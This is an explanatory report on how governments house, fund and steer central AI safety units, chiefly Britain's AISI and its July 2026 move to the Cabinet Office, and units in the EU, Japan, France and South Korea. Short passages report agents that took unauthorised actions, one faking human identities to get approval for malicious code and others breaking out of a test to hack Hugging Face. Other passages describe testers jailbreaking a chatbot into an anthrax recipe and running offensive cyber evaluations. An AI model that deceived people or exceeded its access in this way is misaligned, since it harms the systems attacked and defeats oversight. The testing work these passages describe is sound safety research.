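# Where governments place and how they fund a central AI safety analysis unit

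## What a central AI safety analysis unit does

A central AI safety analysis unit is a government body that tests or studies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and reports its findings to more than one ministry. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American unit is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile of AISI in The Indian Express. These units mostly advise, so their value depends heavily on whether people elsewhere in government can use their findings.

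### How a government divides its work

Most governments split their work by subject. A line ministry is responsible for one policy area, such as health, defence or trade, and has its own minister, budget and specialist officials. This builds expertise, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, points out that each ministry also pursues its own sector's agenda and develops its own culture.

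The centre of government consists of the offices that serve the head of government and the cabinet and steer the ministries. It typically includes the prime minister's or president's office and often the finance ministry and planning bodies, according to the OECD's *Steering from the centre of government in times of complexity*. The SGI Network's *Line Ministries* describes a weekly council in Belgium where the prime minister and 14 line ministers debate every government project, and the prime minister can block an item or return it for redrafting. But the centre can't do the ministries' work for them. The OECD's *Steering government through complexity* says the centre has to convene ministries and agree shared objectives with them.

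A ministry gets its money through an appropriation, a sum that the legislature votes for a stated purpose and period. Before the vote, the finance ministry's budget office and the line ministries work out the amounts; *Budget Offices and Line Ministries* (Tryggvadottir, 2025) treats the two as partners across the budget cycle. A small analysis unit usually gets its share through its host (the ministry, agency or office it belongs to), so its funding depends on the host's minister and finance staff as well as the legislature.

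Governments sometimes move money along with a task, and sometimes assign the task without new money. In April 2026 the British prime minister, Starmer (2026), told parliament that management of the Integrated Security Fund, a cross-government national security fund, had moved from the foreign ministry to the Cabinet Office, along with "associated funding". In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, among other things, and to pay for the work from existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the coming fiscal year.

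A unit's authority can come from a statute, or from a decision by a minister or head of government. The second route is quick, and a later minister can reverse it just as quickly. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the American unit's 2025 name and task list. In July 2026 the British prime minister moved AISI to the Cabinet Office through a machinery-of-government change, which is a transfer of responsibilities between ministries. The UK government's short fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out the move.

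### Why frontier AI risk crosses ministries

Cyber attacks are the most familiar example. A model that can find and exploit software flaws threatens anyone who runs software, including hospitals, power companies, banks and the government itself. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that he, the security minister and the cyber minister at the digital and culture department would jointly lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Later that month, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

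Biological misuse involves a different set of ministries. The New York Times reporter whose article ran in The Indian Express watched AISI staff bombard a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The developer needs that result to repair the model's safeguards. A health ministry also needs it to plan for outbreaks, an interior ministry for policing and a defence ministry for its work on biological weapons. None of them would obviously pay for a team that breaks chatbot safeguards, since most of the benefit would go to the others.

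Loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, is harder to assign to any one ministry. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's experimental Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. The Indian Express reported that one agent created fake online identities to pose as a human while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website. A parliamentary question of February 2026 asked how the technology department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026) began his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, with the general scientific concern and AISI's research. By October he was planning to address the risk by amending a cyber security bill, which suggests that it still had no obvious place in legislation. Nuala Polo of the Ada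 Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI policy, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### The unit's four tasks

The first task is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. AISI evaluates models both before and after companies release them. It has tested more than 30, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the parliamentary record. The American unit has tested models for dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemistry and biology, assessed Chinese models, and measured how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. NIST (2026), the standards agency within the Commerce Department that hosted the unit at the time, also lists agreements in which companies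 waive their terms of service so that government testers can try to break the models' safeguards.

A minister can't learn much from a single test result, so the unit also has to synthesise evidence across models and over time. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, while the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Capabilities and safeguards had both improved, so a minister who saw only one of these findings would probably get the wrong idea. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by DSIT, the science and technology department that then hosted AISI, says the Trends Report is not meant to make policy recommendations.

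A central unit also briefs other parts of government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its insights with departments to help them manage AI risks to critical national infrastructure, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some advice has a more direct route to the prime minister. In mid-2026 AISI listed its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as also the prime minister's AI adviser.

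The remaining task is to support ministries that lack expertise. In February 2025 AISI set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also names the defence ministry's science laboratory as a partner. The American unit has written guidelines to help other federal agencies run evaluations themselves. This is cheaper, but it presumably works only where an agency already has people who can follow the guidelines.

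### From a test to a ministerial decision

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. Eight days later, two British ministers wrote to the country's business leaders about the model, and other public bodies then followed up. Six steps led from the announcement to the letter: access, testing, interpretation, publication, briefing and decision.

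AISI first needed access to the model, which depended on the company's consent. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements, which can fail for reasons that have little to do with AISI. In September 2026 AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to a later model, Mythos 5.1. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest generation, but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

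AISI tested Mythos Preview with two kinds of exercise. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

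Interpretation means deciding how much we can conclude from those numbers. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. AISI published these findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

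The briefing is the least visible step, since neither AISI's account nor the ministers' letter describes it. The decision came on 15 April, when ministers chose to persuade firms rather than compel them. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), writing as technology secretary and security minister, cited AISI's test and asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate and follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, issued its own warning at the same time. In May, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk to finance and planned to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges.

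The ministers' letter omitted some of the science. Kendall and Jarvis repeated the finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before, but left out the caveat that the tests lacked defenders. Journalists at The Record compared the letter with AISI's caveats. The ministers also wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months, whereas AISI's February estimate for cyber was 4.7 months. By May it was still unclear whether the newest models marked a new trend or a one-time jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The letter's advice to install updates is sensible at either speed, but a costlier decision, such as a new legal duty on companies, would depend much more on the omitted details.

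### What the unit is not

Unlike a regulator, which makes binding decisions about companies, AISI does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. British ministers want existing regulators to handle most AI systems at the point of use, such as when a bank or hospital deploys one. AISI helps those regulators with what they can't easily see for themselves. Narayan told a UK Parliament committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and that its work deepens understanding of models before they are deployed.

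A team that promotes AI adoption tries to get ministries and businesses to use more AI. It may need the same technical knowledge as an analysis unit, but it succeeds when usage rises, and a worrying test result makes its job harder. Governments often place the two tasks in the same host organisation. In July 2026, Britain brought AISI, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption together in the Cabinet Office. In the United States, one unit has had both tasks, as NIST listed support for the "diffusion and adoption of AI" among CAISI's focus areas. CAISI still counts as an analysis unit because of its testing, but readers have reason to ask whether the goal of promoting adoption influenced its work.

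A chief scientific adviser's office serves much the same customers as an analysis unit, but covers every scientific subject ministers might need advice on, from epidemics to flooding. It mostly gathers and explains other people's research, and would normally get test results on a frontier model from a body like AISI.

An interministerial committee brings together officials from several ministries to share information and settle disputes. It generally has no laboratory, and its members still answer to their own ministries. The American unit chairs one such committee, a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members in March 2026 included the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The unit acts as the hub for testing, and the committee provides specialists and an audience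 for the unit's work.

### Two hard cases

Some bodies, such as the European Commission's AI Office, both analyse and enforce. Their analysis still meets the definition of central analysis if it covers frontier models and more than one ministry (or its equivalent) receives the findings. A developer that hands its model to AISI can expect help fixing problems. If the tester can also impose fines, the developer has a reason to disclose only what the law requires, but the tester no longer has to rely on goodwill to get the model. It isn't clear which arrangement yields better analysis, but the answer probably depends on how often companies would refuse a voluntary request for access.

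The other hard case is an intelligence agency that tests models in secret. Trump's June 2026 order directs the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA then consults other national security officials and decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the NSA's designation is not a regulator's permit.

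The definition doesn't require publication, so the NSA does a central unit's work, at least for cyber, if it passes its findings to the other departments. An agency that tests models only to improve its own operations and shares the results with nobody doesn't qualify, however good its tests are. Even when findings circulate within government, secrecy makes them harder to check. Anyone could compare the British ministers' letter of April 2026 with the test behind it and notice the missing caveats. When a result is classified, only officials with security clearance can make that comparison, and a ministry with few of them may learn little more than the overall conclusion.

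## Where such units sit in government

A unit's place in government strongly affects whether a health or defence ministry learns of its test results in time. The name of the host gives only a rough idea of that place. Japan's AI Safety Institute has its secretariat in a technical agency but follows policy set by a council that the Cabinet Office leads. In France, two offices jointly steer an institute made up of four older bodies. These arrangements are easier to compare if we split placement into five parts that a government can set separately: the reporting line, the budget line, the hiring rules, control of publication and the legal power to obtain information.

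### The five parts of placement

The reporting line is the chain of people above the head of the unit. Anyone in the chain can usually change the unit's priorities, read its results before outsiders do, and ask for a rewrite. At the European AI Office, the chain runs from the director, Lucilla Sioli, through Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, to the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, according to the encyclopedia article *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. A shorter line gets results to a minister faster, but leaves the unit with less protection if the minister dislikes them. The line can also change for reasons unrelated to the unit's work. In July 2026, for example, the British government announced that it would dissolve the ministry that had overseen AISI, as the law firm Akin reported in *First Cabinet-Level UK AI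 Minister* (2026).

The budget line is the entry in the government's accounts that funds the unit. If the unit has its own line, legislators can see the amount and object to a cut. If it shares its host's line, the host can move money to another project and few people outside will notice. Some hosts have several funders. A slide in *Data related activities in AISI and IPA* (Hiramoto, 2025), by a senior official of Japan's institute, appears to show that the economy ministry, the Digital Agency, the Cabinet Office and other ministries all fund the agency that houses the institute. With several funders, a cut by one hurts less than a cut by a sole funder would, but each can assume that the others will pay.

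Hiring rules determine whom the unit can employ, at what salary, and where those people go afterwards. Companies that build frontier models pay far more than most civil services can, so a unit that has to follow ordinary pay scales will probably struggle to recruit people who know how to test these models. One way round this is secondment, in which another organisation lends an employee for a few years. A presentation from Japan AISI (2024) suggests that the Japanese secretariat relies mainly on secondees. One of its deputy directors at the time had come from the Cabinet's cyber security centre. Secondees bring useful contacts from their home ministry, but they also have a reason not to embarrass it, because they expect to return there.

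Part-time appointments are another option. Akiko Murakami, the executive director of Japan's institute, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. A senior executive would probably not give up a job like that for a civil service salary, but a part-time appointment requires the government to manage conflicts of interest.

Whoever controls publication controls both the wording of a report and its timing. A host that dislikes a finding rarely needs to ban it, because another round of review may delay it until the model is already in wide use. Some delays are justified, though. If a test finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before a fix exists would mostly help attackers. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of delay apart, so it matters whether the unit or its host decides when to publish.

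The last part, legal power to obtain information, applies separately to companies and ministries. A unit may need a company's model, its internal test results or an account of its safeguards. It also needs facts from ministries about what the model could damage, such as which software hospitals run and how many hospitals have installed the latest updates. Laws on AI deal mostly with companies. None of the four units below appears to have a legal power to demand information from a ministry, so they have to rely on committees and goodwill, or the rank of their host.

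### Inside a policy department: the European AI Office

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union, and its departments, called directorates-general, do roughly the work of ministries. The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy. According to the OECD, the Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, some months before the EU's AI Act entered into force. It did so largely by reorganising existing staff. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) describes how the Commission converted a DG CONNECT directorate led by Sioli, who now heads the office.

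The European Commission's AI Office does much more than test models. The Commission lists six units and two advisers, one of them a lead scientific adviser. It also lists lawyers and economists among the staff, as well as technology specialists. One unit deals with AI safety, and others promote research and the use of AI. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*.

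This placement gives the people who study a model unusually easy access to the people who can act against its developer, since both groups work for the same director. They also have a stronger legal position than their counterparts elsewhere. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a questioner that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the office's full powers took effect in August 2026. The fine for certain infringements by the provider of a general-purpose model can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Article 93 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

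These powers cover only the model and its developer. The office has no authority over national health ministries or the hospitals they oversee, and has to work with them through a board on which each member state has a seat. DG CONNECT can get technical help on cyber security from its own specialist unit and from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, so a company may well approach the EU by a route other than the one the AI Act provides.

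The drawback of a policy department is that the same officials study the risk and defend the policy. If the safety unit found that the AI Act missed an important danger, its report would go up through managers who have spent years writing and implementing that law. Those managers control the report's text, and while they might welcome the evidence, they would also have a reason to understate the gap.

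### Inside a technical agency: Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan set up its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, after the G7 countries agreed on shared principles for advanced AI in the Hiroshima AI Process. The secretariat is part of the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), a government-funded technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), the institute's official overview from July, counts 12 participating ministries and agencies, up from 10 in late 2024, along with five related organisations such as the research institute RIKEN.

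The institute's engineers are based at the agency, and the ministries tell them what the government wants to know. Two bodies guide the work. A council led by the Cabinet Office deals with government policy on AI safety. Its members include the National Security Secretariat, the National Cybersecurity Office, the police and the ministries of health and defence. Below it, a steering committee under the institute's director oversees individual projects and reports to the council. The committee was due to meet monthly when the institute was new, according to Japan AISI (2024).

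J-AISI presents this separation as a deliberate choice in its comparison of national structures. It contrasts Britain, where the government put its institute inside a ministry to unify decisions on policy and technology, with Japan, where ministries give the institute policies and directives and the institute then investigates evaluation methods and standards. Japan's arrangement should make it easier for the engineers to report an awkward technical result, because they don't have to defend a policy, but it also gives them less say over which questions they study.

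The institute describes its role as supporting public and private efforts, and none of the tasks it lists involves inspecting a company or giving it orders. Its publications are mostly practical guides, such as how to attack one's own AI system to find weaknesses or how to respond when an AI system causes an incident. It also runs a working group with companies that has subgroups on healthcare and robotics. This work is useful, and a dozen ministries and their industries are unlikely to object to it. They would be much more likely to object to a report naming a particular company's model as dangerous. The economy ministry might worry about investment and the foreign ministry about an ally's company, and both have a seat on the council.

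### A network steered from the prime minister's offices: France's INESIA

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before it hosted an international AI summit. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) says its purpose is to bring together major existing national bodies. The four bodies are ANSSI, the national cyber security agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, a measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation.

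The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) jointly steer France's network. The SGDSN is under the prime minister's office, as Indiplomacy notes, and the DGE is the part of the economy ministry that looks after business. If the national-security office and the pro-business office disagreed over a risky model, the decision would presumably have to go to ministers.

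ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, which prepares the president's defence councils, small meetings on national security. A warning from ANSSI could therefore reach such a meeting without passing through an ordinary ministry. According to *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026), President Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026.

Steering gives less control over money and staff. LNE (2025) says that France 2030, a state investment plan, supports INESIA, but the members have their own staff and programmes. LNE had tested AI systems for more than 15 years before it joined. Inria has launched a research programme, with its own budget, on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026). The network can use this expertise without having to build it. But if SGDSN wanted several Inria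 researchers to drop their projects for an urgent test, it would have to persuade Inria.

INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027 contains eleven projects. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, one gives evaluation tools to the 16 or more national regulators that enforce the AI Act in France, and in another the DGE holds quarterly meetings to keep members informed about the Act. ANSSI leads a third project, SEPIA, on how to test the security of products that contain AI. The agency has since looked for an outside contractor to check its approach to these evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026).

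The plan was less advanced on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. LeMagIT observed that outsiders generally had to accept the developers' own assessments of offensive cyber skills and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. INESIA's members planned to provide a counterweight to these assessments, starting by identifying relevant research and building test datasets. This suggests that France's institute was well connected before it had much independent evidence to share.

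The arrangement may also change. According to a hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, the prime minister announced a national authority for digital technology and AI on 30 April 2026, among other measures against cyber threats to the state. The new authority could become a partner for INESIA or compete with it for the same specialists.

### A research body outside the ministries: Korea's institute at ETRI

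South Korea's AI Safety Institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. It opened in November 2024, before parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate such an institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The law took effect in January 2026. Article 12 gives the institute a statutory basis (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

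At the launch, the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, assured companies that it was not a regulatory agency. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported that a downside of the ETRI affiliation was a shortage of staff for work such as international cooperation. A laboratory can often hire researchers more flexibly than a ministry, but the institute still has to compete with ETRI's other projects for posts.

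ETRI's own finances are changing too. The government is abolishing a system under which Korean state laboratories relied heavily on government-commissioned projects. In September 2026, ETRI's new president said that the laboratory would concentrate on research that the country needs (송, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환*). The change could help the institute if ETRI's leadership counts AI safety as a national mission. A unit's funding can thus depend on a reform unrelated to AI safety.

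The institute's tests of frontier capabilities cover cyber security, national security and autonomous behaviour in the latest Korean and foreign models, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, part of a newspaper series on AI safety. In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on the safety of advanced AI, building on an earlier one between the science ministry and the company, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*.

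The government holds the legal powers rather than the institute. The Act establishes a duty to ensure AI safety in Article 32 and provides for investigations in Article 40 and fines in Article 43. Companies can be fined for defying corrective orders or refusing government inspections, but the ministry has promised a one-year grace period, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). The earliest possible fines would therefore come in early 2027.

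*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that parliament should amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate AI systems after their release, monitor failures and publish its findings. The proposal assumes that the law doesn't clearly authorise this work. The institute can test publicly available models without the amendment, but the amendment would give it clearer legal authority if a ministry or company objected to the published results.

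Other ministries have a say in Korean AI policy through a council that the president chairs. The science minister also consults them before adopting a three-year AI plan, according to the OECD. Defence is largely separate because the Basic Act excludes AI for defence and national security. A defence procurement body has therefore commissioned plans for a second safety organisation, according to ZDNet Korea's *군사용 AI 법적 공백 메운다…국방 AI 안전연구조직 밑그림 본격화*. If the government sets up this organisation, two Korean units may test similar models under different secrecy rules.

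| Type | Host | Formal link to other ministries | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a policy department: European AI Office | DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department | Board with a seat for each member state | Mandatory information requests and access to models; the Commission can fine developers or request withdrawal of a model |
| Inside a technical agency: J-AISI | IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Council of participating ministries, led by the Cabinet Office | None listed over companies |
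| Network steered from the prime minister's offices: INESIA | Four member bodies; SGDSN and DGE steer them | Joint steering by a security office and a business office; support for national regulators | No separate powers apparent; members keep their own |
| Research body outside the ministries: Korea's AI Safety Institute | ETRI | Through the science ministry and the president's AI council | No power to fine; the government can investigate companies and issue corrective orders |

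### A model that can break into hospitals

Suppose that the same team of testers, with the same equipment, works in each of these four places. A company has just released a new model. The team builds a copy of a typical hospital network, and the model breaks in and locks the patient records. It gets in through a flaw in a common appointment-booking program, and its maker doesn't know about the flaw.

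Besides the model's developer, the booking program's maker needs the technical details to write a fix, and hospitals need to know what to switch off until the fix arrives. Once it is available, keeping the problem secret mostly harms hospitals that haven't installed it.

In Brussels, the AI Office's safety unit learns of the danger first, followed by Sioli and the colleagues who run investigations, then Viola and Virkkunen. Any of them could hold back a report, and an investigation of the developer would give them a respectable reason, since officials seldom publish evidence while they're building a case. ENISA might learn of the danger separately if the developer has given it the model. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and, if the legal conditions are met, request that it restrict or withdraw the model. It can't order a hospital in Lyon or Kraków to disconnect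 its booking system, so the warning has to reach national authorities, some of which will act faster than others.

Japan has nearly the opposite strengths. The testers inside IPA hear first and tell their director, and the finding can then go to a council that already includes the health ministry, the cyber security office and the police. Those officials are much closer to the hospitals than anyone in DG CONNECT. Waiting for a regular monthly committee meeting could lose weeks, although in an emergency someone would presumably phone. Having so many participants could make publication harder. IPA's two supervising bodies have an obvious interest in the report, and any council member could ask for time to study it. J-AISI itself could only ask the developer to fix or withdraw the model.

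In France, the route a test result takes depends on which member of INESIA employs the testers. If they work at ANSSI, the agency's leadership and SGDSN hear first, and the prime minister could know within hours. ANSSI can warn hospitals itself, and France has regional centres that respond to computer security incidents. But SGDSN could also keep the result secret on national-security grounds. If the testers work at Inria, SGDSN may not hear until someone in the network tells it. Inria's researchers are used to publishing their work, and because SGDSN only steers them, it would find it harder to delay their paper than a report from ANSSI, its own agency.

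France would also have trouble compelling anyone to act. ANSSI's wider powers depend on a bill that would apply the EU's newer cyber security rules, and Loupia reports that the National Assembly had still not debated it in full session almost two years after the deadline. The French government would have to turn to the Commission for measures against the model itself, since the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office would then want to see the evidence, and SGDSN would have to decide how much of it to share.

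At ETRI, the testers and their director learn of a test result first. The developer might learn of it almost as soon if the test took place under an agreement like the one with OpenAI. The science ministry is next. The health ministry has to wait to be told, because the institute has no standing council of ministries like Japan's. ETRI's management or the science ministry could probably delay publication, because they control the institute's posts and money. The developer's size does not give it a veto, but the institute would have to consider whether an early report might lose it the developer's cooperation on the next model. If the developer refused to make changes, the science ministry could investigate and issue a corrective order where the law applied. The developer could ignore that order without being fined until the grace period ends.

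Any of these governments might also learn of the finding from abroad. The EU, France, Japan, South Korea and six other countries belong to an international network of AI evaluation bodies, so the French cyber agency could conceivably learn about the booking program from South Korea before hearing about it from Inria.

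## The British unit's move from a technology ministry to the Cabinet Office

Britain's AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported to the prime minister. It then became an institute inside a technology ministry, and it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when a new prime minister abolished that ministry.

### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023 and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair and reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. But the team belonged to DSIT, the science and technology department, which was only a few months old. So we should measure any benefit of the 2026 move against a taskforce that already had direct access to the prime minister, though it was outside his office.

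In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which stayed in DSIT. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. To check whether a model's weapon recipe would work, for instance, a tester has to know what a working recipe looks like. The paper also argued that governments had to understand AI better before they could make effective rules for it.

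Critics objected that the institute might slow innovation or duplicate AI companies' own tests, as Eastern Eye recalled in 2026. Some duplication is useful because a company's testers work for the firm that wants to sell the model. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) emphasized that the institute does not have this conflict of interest.

While AISI was in DSIT, the technology secretary answered for it in Parliament. Peter Kyle, who held that post when AISI took its present name, promised in a 2025 letter to keep both Houses informed about its work. The new name emphasised security, but Kyle's letter also cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI wrote to the prime minister about that danger in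 November 2026.

### The new centre of government

Andy Burnham announced the closure of DSIT on 21 July 2026, his first full day as prime minister, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* (2026). He also created the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which combines 10 Downing Street, a new Manchester branch called No 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and the cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, leads the OPMC. Louise Haigh, the minister for the Cabinet Office, also works there.

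The UK government explained AISI's move as a way to speed up the use of AI across the civil service, not as a safety measure. "To deliver this step change", the Cabinet Office would take over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, and AISI. In the same reorganisation, the government moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers for threats to national security, from the Cabinet Office to the business department to slim down the centre. So the government doesn't seem to have moved AISI out of a general view that security analysis belongs next to the prime minister. AISI may have moved simply because the rest of AI policy did.

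The OPMC also houses a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Patrick Vallance as the Taskforce's chair. Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and most recently science minister, reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce, which reports to him and to Romeo. Presumably Vallance advises and Narayan takes the daily decisions, but the announcement doesn't explain whose view prevails if they disagree.

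The Vaccine Taskforce is again the model. The Cabinet Office said it showed that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can achieve extraordinary things. It credited Vallance with leading the taskforce, although the investor Kate Bingham chaired it during the main period of vaccine buying. Bingham reported to the prime minister, but her team sat in the business department. The precedent therefore supports a direct reporting line more than a place in the Cabinet Office.

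The Vaccine Taskforce is also an awkward precedent for AI. Bingham's team had to obtain enough doses of a vaccine that worked, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. Vallance's Taskforce has to transform public services, raise growth, and direct the government's whole AI strategy, so Burnham could not judge its success by any single number. The announcement contains little about safety, and Vallance's statement was about growth and public services.

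Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and he attends cabinet. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, sent him a letter addressed to both departments (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what the government had learned from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

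The rest of Onwurah's letter concerned ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to keep both jobs. Narayan would presumably handle that issue in his science post and the letter's safety questions in his Cabinet Office post. Onwurah signed as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which still had the name of a ministry that no longer existed.

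### What went elsewhere

DSIT had kept AI, online safety, telecoms and science under one secretary of state. Burnham divided them among three departments.

| Responsibility | Department since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office |
| Online safety, false information online, telecoms, digital skills, the Government Digital Service | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
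| Science and innovation | BIST |

Digital identity policy also moved from the Cabinet Office to DCMS. According to Global Government Forum, most of DSIT's functions went to DCMS, so AISI and most of its former colleagues ended up in different departments.

This matters for some of AISI's work. If its testers found that a popular chatbot could easily be talked into helping an adult groom a child, they might disagree with the officials responsible for online safety about what to do. Before July, both teams worked for the same secretary of state, who could settle the dispute. Now the online safety officials are in DCMS, so it would have to be settled between departments. Narayan's second post gives AISI a link to science policy in BIST, but he has no post in DCMS.

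The government also separated some closely related jobs. The Cabinet Office leads on getting civil servants to use AI, while the Government Digital Service (GDS), which modernises public services, belongs to DCMS. If AISI finds a serious weakness in a model that several departments use, it will probably need to tell both.

### Whether the AI Taskforce runs AISI

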